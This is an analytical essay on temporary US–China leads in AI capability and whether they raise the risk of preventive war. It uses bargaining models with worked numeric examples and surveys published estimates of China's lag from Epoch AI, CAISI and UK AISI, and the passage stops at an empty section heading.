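# Forecasting Temporary Leads in AI Capability and the Risk of Conflict They Create

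## What a temporary AI lead is, and the argument that it is dangerous

A temporary lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period in which one state's best AI systems are more capable than a rival's and both states expect the gap to change. Scholars of international security worry about such periods because the leading state has a reason to use its advantage before losing it, and the rival may act before the period ends. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), analysts going back to Thucydides have treated uneven growth and the power shifts it produces as a cause of war.

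Suppose that in January a company in country A finishes an AI system that finds security holes in military software far faster than anything its rival, country B, has. B's engineers expect to have an equally good system by September. Until then, A may be able to break into B's air defence network while B cannot break into A's, so A's generals have about eight months to use the advantage. B's government fears that the lead could grow to two years, because A is using the new system to help build the next one, and that by then B might have no way to counter A. If B intends to act against the data centres where A trains and runs its systems, it therefore has a reason to do so in spring rather than wait until autumn.

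The two main rivals are the United States and China, and most public estimates put the best American models about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

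### Leads, lags and windows

A state's lead is how far its AI is ahead of another state's, and the other state's lag is the same gap. People usually give it in months, as the time the follower will need to match the leader's present level. The lead is therefore a forecast, although the published figures measure past gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on an index of capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains such a figure in terms of test results: on several dozen tests, the strongest Chinese models roughly match what American ones had achieved six and a half months before.

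Suppose L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) is the follower's. The backward figure, b, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so F(t) = L(t − b). The forward figure, f, is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so F(t + f) = L(t). The two are equal if the lag is still the same when the follower reaches that level. If the follower is about to slow down, f is already longer than b, but the difference won't show up in the scores for some months. A government that wants to know how much time it has needs f but can measure only b.

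Much of the present gap is due to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Sullivan credited the American lead largely to better access to advanced chips. Compute is also the most physical part of an AI programme, which makes it the easiest to strike. Rendall and colleagues discuss strikes on data centres and expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

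Most of the literature on danger focuses more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, than on today's models. Definitions differ in the details. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans. OpenAI's charter, which Lawfare quotes, requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* requires only that AI match humans. A system that equals a good analyst but needs a person to check it every hour could meet one of these definitions and not another, so two governments could watch the same system and disagree about whether the race was over. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and means AI vastly better than humans at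 nearly all cognitive tasks.

The eight months in the example are a window of opportunity for A, a period in which it can gain by acting because it expects its advantage to fade. The same months are a window of vulnerability for B, which is exposed until it catches up.

A preventive attack aims to stop an unfavourable change in the balance of power that the attacker expects later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the other side is about to strike. If B bombs A's data centres in March because it expects to be helpless by the following year, the attack is preventive. If B fires because its satellites show A fuelling missiles, it is pre-emptive. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes rivals acting "pre-emptively" before an adversary reaches decisive AI, even though that adversary need not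 be about to strike. The distinction matters because a forecast of AI leads bears mainly on preventive attacks, which depend on a trend over months or years. The two kinds can still overlap. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

An "attack" could be anything from a cyberattack on a training run to war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could include such a cyberattack.

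### Two temptations

A temporary lead can tempt both sides to act early because of different forecasts. The leader, A, expects the gap to shrink and is tempted to use its advantage first. It might press the follower, B, over a disputed border while B's defences are open, or it might target B's AI programme so that B never catches up. B is tempted to act early because it expects the gap to widen, or because it expects A to do something irreversible before the gap shrinks.

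The state that leads in AI may be more likely to attack than the state that is behind, although much of the writing on AI and war is about the latter. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure adversaries who might attack to keep it from getting powerful AI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, worked through three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms, but preventive attack relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to decide whether to attack based on a prediction. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on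 strategic responses to an AGI race, considers both positions. It asks how leaders would respond if a competitor seemed poised to win and, separately, how they would respond if they had won and then faced challengers.

All of this assumes that the lead would stay temporary, which some people in the industry doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead could be turned into a lasting one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems took over improving AI and progress accelerated sharply. Patell and Guest also allow that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. However, Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

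The difference strongly affects both sides' incentives. If everyone knows that a lead will fade harmlessly, B can wait. Patell and Guest make a related point that a rival who expects to catch up only needs to believe the leader's promise to hold back for long enough, not forever. If everyone knows that the lead is permanent, A has no deadline, though B may be desperate. The difficult case is a lead that will fade unless A acts to make it permanent. Both sides then know that A has a limited time to do so and that B has the same limited time to stop it.

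### The argument in five premises

The case for treating such periods as dangerous, and for thinking that forecasters could give warning of them, has five premises.

1. One side gains a lead in AI.
2. It can turn that lead into force, or into coercion that works.
3. Both sides expect the lead to change.
4. Attack or sabotage then looks better, to at least one of them, than waiting or bargaining.
5. Someone can know beforehand when all of this will hold.

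Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the next. Even if A has better models, it may not be able to win a battle with them, and a state that could win a battle may still prefer a deal.

The claim that one side can gain a lead is the least controversial of the five, since one side already leads on most measures. It is less clear whose lead it is, because American companies build the models, not the American government. Patell and Guest answer that the government can buy what it needs from the companies, and that adversaries may assume close ties whether or not they exist. They cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power, a belief that is enough to create the follower's temptation.

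Turning a lead in models into force is a much bigger step. Patell and Guest list speculative capabilities that powerful AI might provide, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations. The extreme version is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals, and they think it "not at all clear" that one is possible. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the gain from having AGI first is smaller than it looks, because militaries adapt under pressure and great-power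 wars seldom yield decisive victories. These objections are strongest against the idea that a leader could dominate all its rivals. The argument requires only that a leader could coerce a rival over one dispute, and an advantage in one field for a few months might still be enough for that.

Almost everyone expects the American lead to change, but they disagree about the direction. In early October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models lagged by only 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the lag could reach nine months because of American export controls and American firms' crackdown on distillation (training one model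 on the outputs of another, which lets a follower copy part of a leader's progress). The two reports use different measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a government could find support in them for either fear, and if Washington believed the first and Beijing the second, both would expect their position to worsen with time.

Beliefs about the size of a lead can also diverge from what evaluations measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. She argues that Americans keep seeing China as about to catch up even though evaluations over the past year consistently show it behind. In China, the uncertainty is about the technology itself. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than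 in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will ever scale to superintelligence. A trailing country that does not expect superintelligence has little reason to fight over who builds it first.

Attacking might then look better than waiting because, according to the theory of preventive war, a state that will soon be much stronger has trouble making promises that anyone believes. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a party that is about to outmatch the rest of the world and cannot credibly commit to not disempowering everyone else. Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but list reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.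 As a counterexample, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. They think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at speed. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates of the risk of preventive conflict and the RAND work at the low end.

Forecasters most need the claim about timing, and it can be false even if the other four hold. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. According to the essay on mutually assured cooperation, people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. Specialists also disagree about which period is most dangerous. The contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial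 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider both the ambiguous period before AGI and the fast competitive race itself as possible sources of the greatest risk. Beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. Import AI, a newsletter that summarised the RAND study, answered the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". That belief can spread through a government well before or well after the capability arrives.

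The danger is just as real when the timing is uncertain. Suppose A is ahead and could use its lead to cripple B, and B would rather fight than let that happen, but nobody can tell whether the point of no return will come in March or in November. If B is going to act at all, it has a reason to do so before March.

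## Why a shift in power can make attacking look better than waiting

War destroys things that both sides value, so an expected shift in power does not by itself explain why they would fight. If A and B agree that A would win a war with probability 0.8, B could give A about four-fifths of what they are disputing, and both would be better off than if they fought. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a theory of war between rational governments must explain why they fail to make such a deal. He found two convincing explanations. Governments may hide or misstate what they know about their own strength and resolve, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

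Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) describes its logic as "better-now-than-later". Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare connect this logic to windows of opportunity and vulnerability, and propose that war is more likely when states' relative power fluctuates. Van Evera's *Causes of War* includes such fluctuations among five conditions that make war more likely, but he thinks they are rare today and that policymakers often see them where they don't exist. According to Fearon, Levy argues that preventive considerations are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

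Fearon thought that the usual accounts of preventive war didn't explain why the two states fail to make a deal. A declining state may fear its rival's future strength, but the rival has good reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it should offer concessions now and promise more later. The declining state can't rely on that promise. In the example from the previous section, A can break into B's air defences until about September. In spring, B might accept A's line on their disputed border and promise to respect it for good. But A's government can foresee that by October B will be much stronger and have a reason to reopen the question. The deal can fail even if B is sincere and both governments agree exactly about who is stronger and when that will change. A doesn't have to expect an attack, either. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after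 its rival has grown stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. A rising state can credibly offer at most everything it controls today, plus whatever part of the future it could not later win back by fighting. If the declining state could get more than that from a war now, no credible offer is enough. War wastes resources, so avoiding it leaves a surplus to share. A small shift in power uses up only part of that surplus, but a shift larger than the surplus within one period leads to war. In Powell's simplest version, with very patient states, this happens if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that fighting destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the fall must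 exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It claims that both causes of war he identifies, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### A worked example

Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 per period to whoever holds it, and both sides value a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Holding it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war keeps it forever, and the loser gets nothing. The leader, A, has a 0.8 chance of winning today, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to A.

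If A waits, B gives it the full stake for one period, worth 1, which is the most B can offer. A's chance of winning a war then falls to 0.5. From then on, B gives A only what A could get by fighting, or nothing if A would expect to lose more from a war than it gained. Fighting would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to A, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. That is less than A expects to get by attacking now, so A attacks.

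Both sides would do better with a permanent split that gave A 70 per cent than with a war. A would get 7 instead of 6, and B would get 3, more than the 2 it could expect from a war even if the fighting did it no damage. But after the shift B can push A down to 3 and keep the other 7, so A has no reason to believe B would stick to the split.

Whether A attacks depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance falls only to 0.78, its later war is worth 5.8, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.22, so A waits. The break-even point is a fall to about 0.756, a little over four percentage points. Fearon's general condition gives the same answers. In his model, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. The right side is 0.02 in both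 cases. The left side is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 with the large shift and slightly below zero with the small one.

The speed of a shift in power matters because a slow decline gives B time to compensate A. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over ten periods, at three points a period. In the first period, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 6.13 to A, compared with 6 for attacking, and waiting remains better in every later period. A's chance falls as far as it would in a sudden shift, but in each period B can give A more than A loses by delaying the attack. If the same fall came within a single month, B could offer A only a month's worth of the stake beforehand. The prospect of automated AI research therefore matters even if the eventual balance of power would be the same either way, because it could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

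A first-strike advantage is an extreme case of a fast shift in power. Fearon shows that no deal can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war. Powell treats this as another power shift, since a state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. A secret way into an enemy's air defences might work like this if the enemy could close it any day. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, noting that the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks such advantages make other disputes harder to settle because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep.

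A concession can also shift power. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. Advanced chips plausibly have the same property, because a country that receives them in a settlement can use them to build better AI and then demand more. But Powell reports Fearon's later finding that two sides can keep adjusting the deal without fighting if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that shifts the balance sharply. Chips delivered in instalments would probably shift it gradually, but a copy of a finished frontier model might not.

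The example assumes that B, once stronger, will take everything it can. Powell's condition identifies the cases in which war follows even if the rising state takes no more than it could win by fighting. If war would also reduce B's payoff by 2, B could expect to win 3 by fighting after the shift, so it could leave A with 7. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to A, and A would wait. If A's chance of winning after the shift were below about 0.36, even a restrained B could not offer A enough to make it wait. Between 0.36 and 0.756, A's choice depends on how it expects B to behave, which measurements of AI capabilities cannot settle.

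### How sure the attacker has to be

So far we have assumed that A knows how its chance of winning will change, but no government knows this. Suppose instead that A's chance falls to 0.5 with probability q and otherwise stays at 0.8. At a war cost of 2, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3q + 6(1 − q)) = 6.4 − 2.7q. Attacking is worth 6, so it is better than waiting only if q is above about 15 per cent.

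The threshold is low because attacking unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake for A than failing to attack before a real shift. If A attacks and the shift was never coming, A is only 0.4 worse off than if it had waited. If A waits and the shift comes, A is 2.3 worse off than if it had attacked. A forecast can therefore be enough to justify an attack even when the government knows the forecast is probably wrong.

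Higher costs raise the threshold, to about 22 per cent at a cost of 4 and 44 per cent at a cost of 6. At costs above 7, A always does better by waiting, because it gets at least 1 by waiting and less than 1 by fighting. Applied mechanically, Fearon's formula implies that A would still attack at costs far above 7, but only because it also implies that B would demand more than the whole stake. Nuclear retaliation would put the cost of most wars between great powers far above the range in which A attacks.

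These thresholds also depend on B conceding everything for one period. If A gets only 80 per cent of the stake while it waits, the threshold at a cost of 2 drops from 15 to about 7 per cent. If A gets 60 per cent, which is what war is worth to it, any chance of the shift makes attacking better than waiting. A leader therefore has more reason to attack when it gains little from its present position than when its rival is already making large concessions.

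### A follower facing a growing lead

B can face the same choice when it expects A's lead to grow. Suppose B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now and expects that chance to fall to 0.2. If war reduces B's payoff by 2, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If B waits, A gives it the full stake for one period, which is worth 1. But fighting later would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, so A can then leave B with nothing. B attacks because waiting is worth 1 in total and fighting now is worth 3.

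B still needs stronger grounds for attacking than A did, because it is less likely to win a war and so has less to gain from one. The fall is 30 points in both cases, but at a war cost of 2, B needs to be about 26 per cent sure of the fall before it attacks, compared with 15 per cent for A. If war costs more than 4, B never attacks.

| Cost of war | Leader: fight now | Leader: wait, if the shift comes | Confidence the leader needs | Confidence the follower needs |
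|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3.7 | 15% | 26% |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 22% | attack never pays |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 44% | attack never pays |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | attack never pays | attack never pays |

A follower that has already fallen far behind has even less reason to attack. If B's chance of winning is down to 0.2 today, losses of 2 would cancel out its expected gain from a war, and it does better to accept what it can get without fighting. So if B is going to attack, it has to do so while its odds are still decent, which probably means acting early, on weaker evidence about where A's programme is going. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that states are relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, though the arithmetic is not specific to AI.

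The follower, B, has more reason to attack if it expects losing to be worse than having nothing, which is the worst outcome in the example. A government may expect this if it believes a rival's superintelligence would dominate it permanently. If losing, whether in a war now or through the growth of A's lead, is worth −5 to B instead of zero, the highest war cost at which B would still attack rises from 4 to 6. B's beliefs about what A would do with a decisive advantage could therefore matter as much as its estimate of when A will have one.

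### When the rival's progress is hard to see

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military strength. If A can see B begin to build a new weapon, A can deter B by threatening to attack before the weapon is ready, and war is avoided. War becomes likely when B could finish the weapon before A noticed. B is then tempted to build it in secret, and A, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building anything.

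In their model, more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that were not arming. The worked example shows why. At a war cost of 2, a leader attacks when it puts the chance of a shift at 20 per cent. If its estimates are well calibrated, four out of five such attacks fall on a rival that was not about to catch up. At a cost of 6, the same leader would wait until the chance was above 44 per cent, so it would make fewer such mistakes.

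AI only partly fits their model. A threat might deter investment in a secret military programme to build a more powerful system. But much AI progress comes from companies trying to sell products, and a government that threatened war over it would in effect be demanding that its rival give up a large part of its economy. To that extent, AI looks more like the economic growth in the older models.

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a new military technology that states may acquire at an uncertain date. When only one side has it, war is more likely if the other side is likely to get it and would gain a large, lasting increase in power by doing so. Their later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), models one state working towards nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. The observer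 has little reason to attack while success looks remote, but is more tempted to as its estimate of the remaining time shrinks.

Whether attacking looks better than waiting depends on the chance that the rival will succeed before the observer can act again. Suppose A is certain that B will catch up at some point in the next 20 periods and thinks each period equally likely. The chance that it happens in the first period is only 5 per cent, so at a war cost of 2, A waits. If 14 periods pass and B still hasn't caught up, only six are left. The chance for the next one is then about 17 per cent, and A attacks simply because time has passed. A might instead take the long delay as a sign that B's programme is struggling and move back the date by which it expects B to catch up, which would make attacking less tempting. The same delay could therefore lead analysts to recommend either attacking or waiting.

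### Speeding up instead of attacking

A state that expects the balance of power to change can also try to speed up its AI development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this as a game in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and the other will benefit less. If either accelerates, the model subtracts an amount, c, from both countries' payoffs to represent dangers such as misuse, loss of control over AGI or conflict between great powers.

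Let V₁ be the payoff from getting AGI first and V₂ the payoff from getting it second. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates, which the authors assume is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If V₁ = 10, V₂ = 4, x = 0.2 and c = 1, the left side is 1.8. If both countries hold back, each can expect 7. If only one accelerates, it can expect 7.8 and the other 4.2. If both accelerate, each can expect 6. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with less than if both had held back.

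If c is greater than the left side, the game becomes a coordination game. With c = 3, accelerating alone yields only 5.8, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, which yields 4 rather than 2.2. A false rumour that the rival has accelerated could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

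Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p. In the simplest version, where each country sticks to one pace, mutual restraint holds if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) − c] < C − F,

where C is what a country earns from ordinary AI progress each round if both hold back, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With the dilemma numbers above, the term in square brackets is 0.8. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, restraint has to earn a country only about 0.09 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 0.8 more. A forecast that AGI is close can thus make restraint harder to sustain, whether or not the forecast is right.

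The game has no option to attack, and it gives both countries the same payoffs and beliefs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that different perceptions, or an advantage to coming second, could change the result. The game's main gap here is that it omits how speeding up affects the other side's reasons to attack. If B accelerates to shorten its window of vulnerability, A's advantage fades faster. In the worked example, A has no reason to fight when the decline is three points a period, but it does when the decline is five.

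*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes hostile action. In its simplest game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, or repeated play. In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated play can instead help cooperation. The disagreement suggests that conclusions about whether rivals will learn to cooperate depend heavily on which moves the modeller allows. Root does find that growing shared risks, such as misuse or proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

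Powell shows that the cost of racing can also be a reason to fight, because a state that must spend heavily every year to deter its rival may prefer a war that would end the expense. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. This motive doesn't require an expected shift in power, so a forecaster who looked only for such shifts would miss it.

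### Which assumptions matter most

The models above treat each state as a single decision-maker that bears all the losses from its wars. Fearon acknowledges that this is a simplification, since leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Powell gives an example in which both countries as a whole would be better off at peace, but one fights anyway because victory would help its ruling faction stay in power. Suppose a government has an even chance of staying in power in peacetime and an 80 per cent chance after winning a war. It has an 80 per cent chance of victory, the war would destroy a tenth of the stake, and whichever faction rules must give its domestic rivals a tenth of what the country has. Under Powell's formula, even an offer of the whole stake would not persuade that government to keep the peace. Treating states as single decision-makers can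 therefore understate the risk of war, but it can also overstate the risk if officials or companies that would suffer from a war are able to block it.

Uncertainty about the cost of war makes waiting somewhat more attractive, at least if A would learn the cost by waiting. Suppose A thinks a war is equally likely to cost 2 or 6, and will know which by the next period. A must then think the shift is about 27 per cent likely before it attacks, compared with 22 per cent if the cost were certain to be 4. The difference is modest because the shift may destroy A's advantage before A can use what it has learned.

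Private information makes any single war harder to predict. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If he is right, a forecaster might identify a dangerous year and still be unable to tell whether war will come. Fearon thinks fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but that it would be hard to show that this fear alone caused the war.

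The most doubtful assumption for AI is that victory is permanent. An attack on data centres might only delay a rival that still has its engineers and can buy more chips. Suppose A's attack succeeds with probability 0.8 and lowers A's payoff by 2, as before, but success gives A the full stake for only five periods. After that, B has rebuilt and A gets the 3 it would have had after the shift. Failure still wins A nothing. The attack is then worth about 2.7, less than the 3.7 from waiting. It would have to hold B back for at least nine periods to be better than waiting, so A's decision would depend on how quickly B could rebuild.

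## How the size of an AI lead is measured

Anyone can calculate a follower's lag from published scores by finding when the leader first did as well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On 6 November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145.1. The first American model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking was a little under seven months behind.

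The measured lag depends heavily on the date. Alibaba had released a model with almost the same score on 25 July, a little over three months after o3. The leading Chinese models that followed in the autumn did no better, so by this rule China's lag kept growing and passed eight months before the end of the year. (Epoch's published minimum is four months, so it probably treats the jumps between releases a little differently.) A single measurement may fall just after the follower's release or just before its next one, so an average over several years is a better guide.

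The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, and at recent rates of progress the American frontier takes more than three months to improve by that much. With a score at the top of the interval, Kimi K2 Thinking would have beaten o3 and the lag would have been shorter.

### Converting months into capability

A lead can also be measured as a gap in capability, which is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same day. If the leader's score rises steadily by r points a year and the follower is b months behind, the gap is r × b/12 points. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 9 points. Epoch AI later estimated the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a gap of about 8 points.

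Real scores don't rise steadily. On 6 November 2025 the best American model was about 5 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. This widened the gap to almost 9 points, although the lag in time had grown by only twelve days.

The gap can also be measured by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. If time horizons double every four months, a seven-month lead means that the leader's time horizon is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times the follower's. When the leader's is eight hours, the follower's is about two hours and 20 minutes.

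Suppose both sides start to progress three times as fast, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research. If the follower stays seven months behind, the gap on Epoch's index triples to about 26 points. Time horizons would double about every 40 days, and the leader's would be about 38 times as long as the follower's. If the gap stayed at 9 points instead, the lag would shrink to a little over two months. Which happens depends on why the follower is behind, so a forecaster can't assume that a lag measured today will matter as much militarily in a faster race.

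Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. A follower that stayed exactly seven months behind throughout would have trailed by between 4 and 5 points at the earlier pace and by nearly twice as many at the new one.

Both measures matter for the incentives described in the previous section, because A's chance of winning a war depends on the capability gap and the time A has to act depends on the lag.

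### Estimates of the present gap

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It gives equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

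CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Two months later, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so the lag was about six months.

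The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run, trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Jake Sullivan, a former official, estimated six months, but this was a judgement and came without a method. In late November Ahmed reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

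| Source | Date or period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | 6 months |
| NDTV, on UK AISI | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
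| The Harvard Crimson, on Sullivan | October 2026 | China and the United States | About 6 months |
| Ahmed, on Epoch | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models isn't a direct comparison of countries, because OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The figure is still some evidence about China's lag, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. If Chinese models were the best open-weight ones for most of 2026, China's average lag then can't have been much above four months on Epoch's index. Ahmed's higher figure from November might mean that the gap had widened again, or only that the Chinese companies were between releases.

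The same comparison shows that converting between months and points is imprecise. Epoch AI gives the average gap since January 2026 as four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, four months should equal fewer than 5 points. An earlier version gave three months and 7 points. A plausible explanation is that the lag in months is measured when an open-weight model catches up, while the average in points also includes the weeks after a closed model has jumped ahead.

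Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart from May shows it widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. UK AISI found it narrowing. The evaluators used different tests, and part of the disagreement could come from the units, since a constant lag in months becomes a widening gap in points whenever progress speeds up.

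### Why the estimates differ

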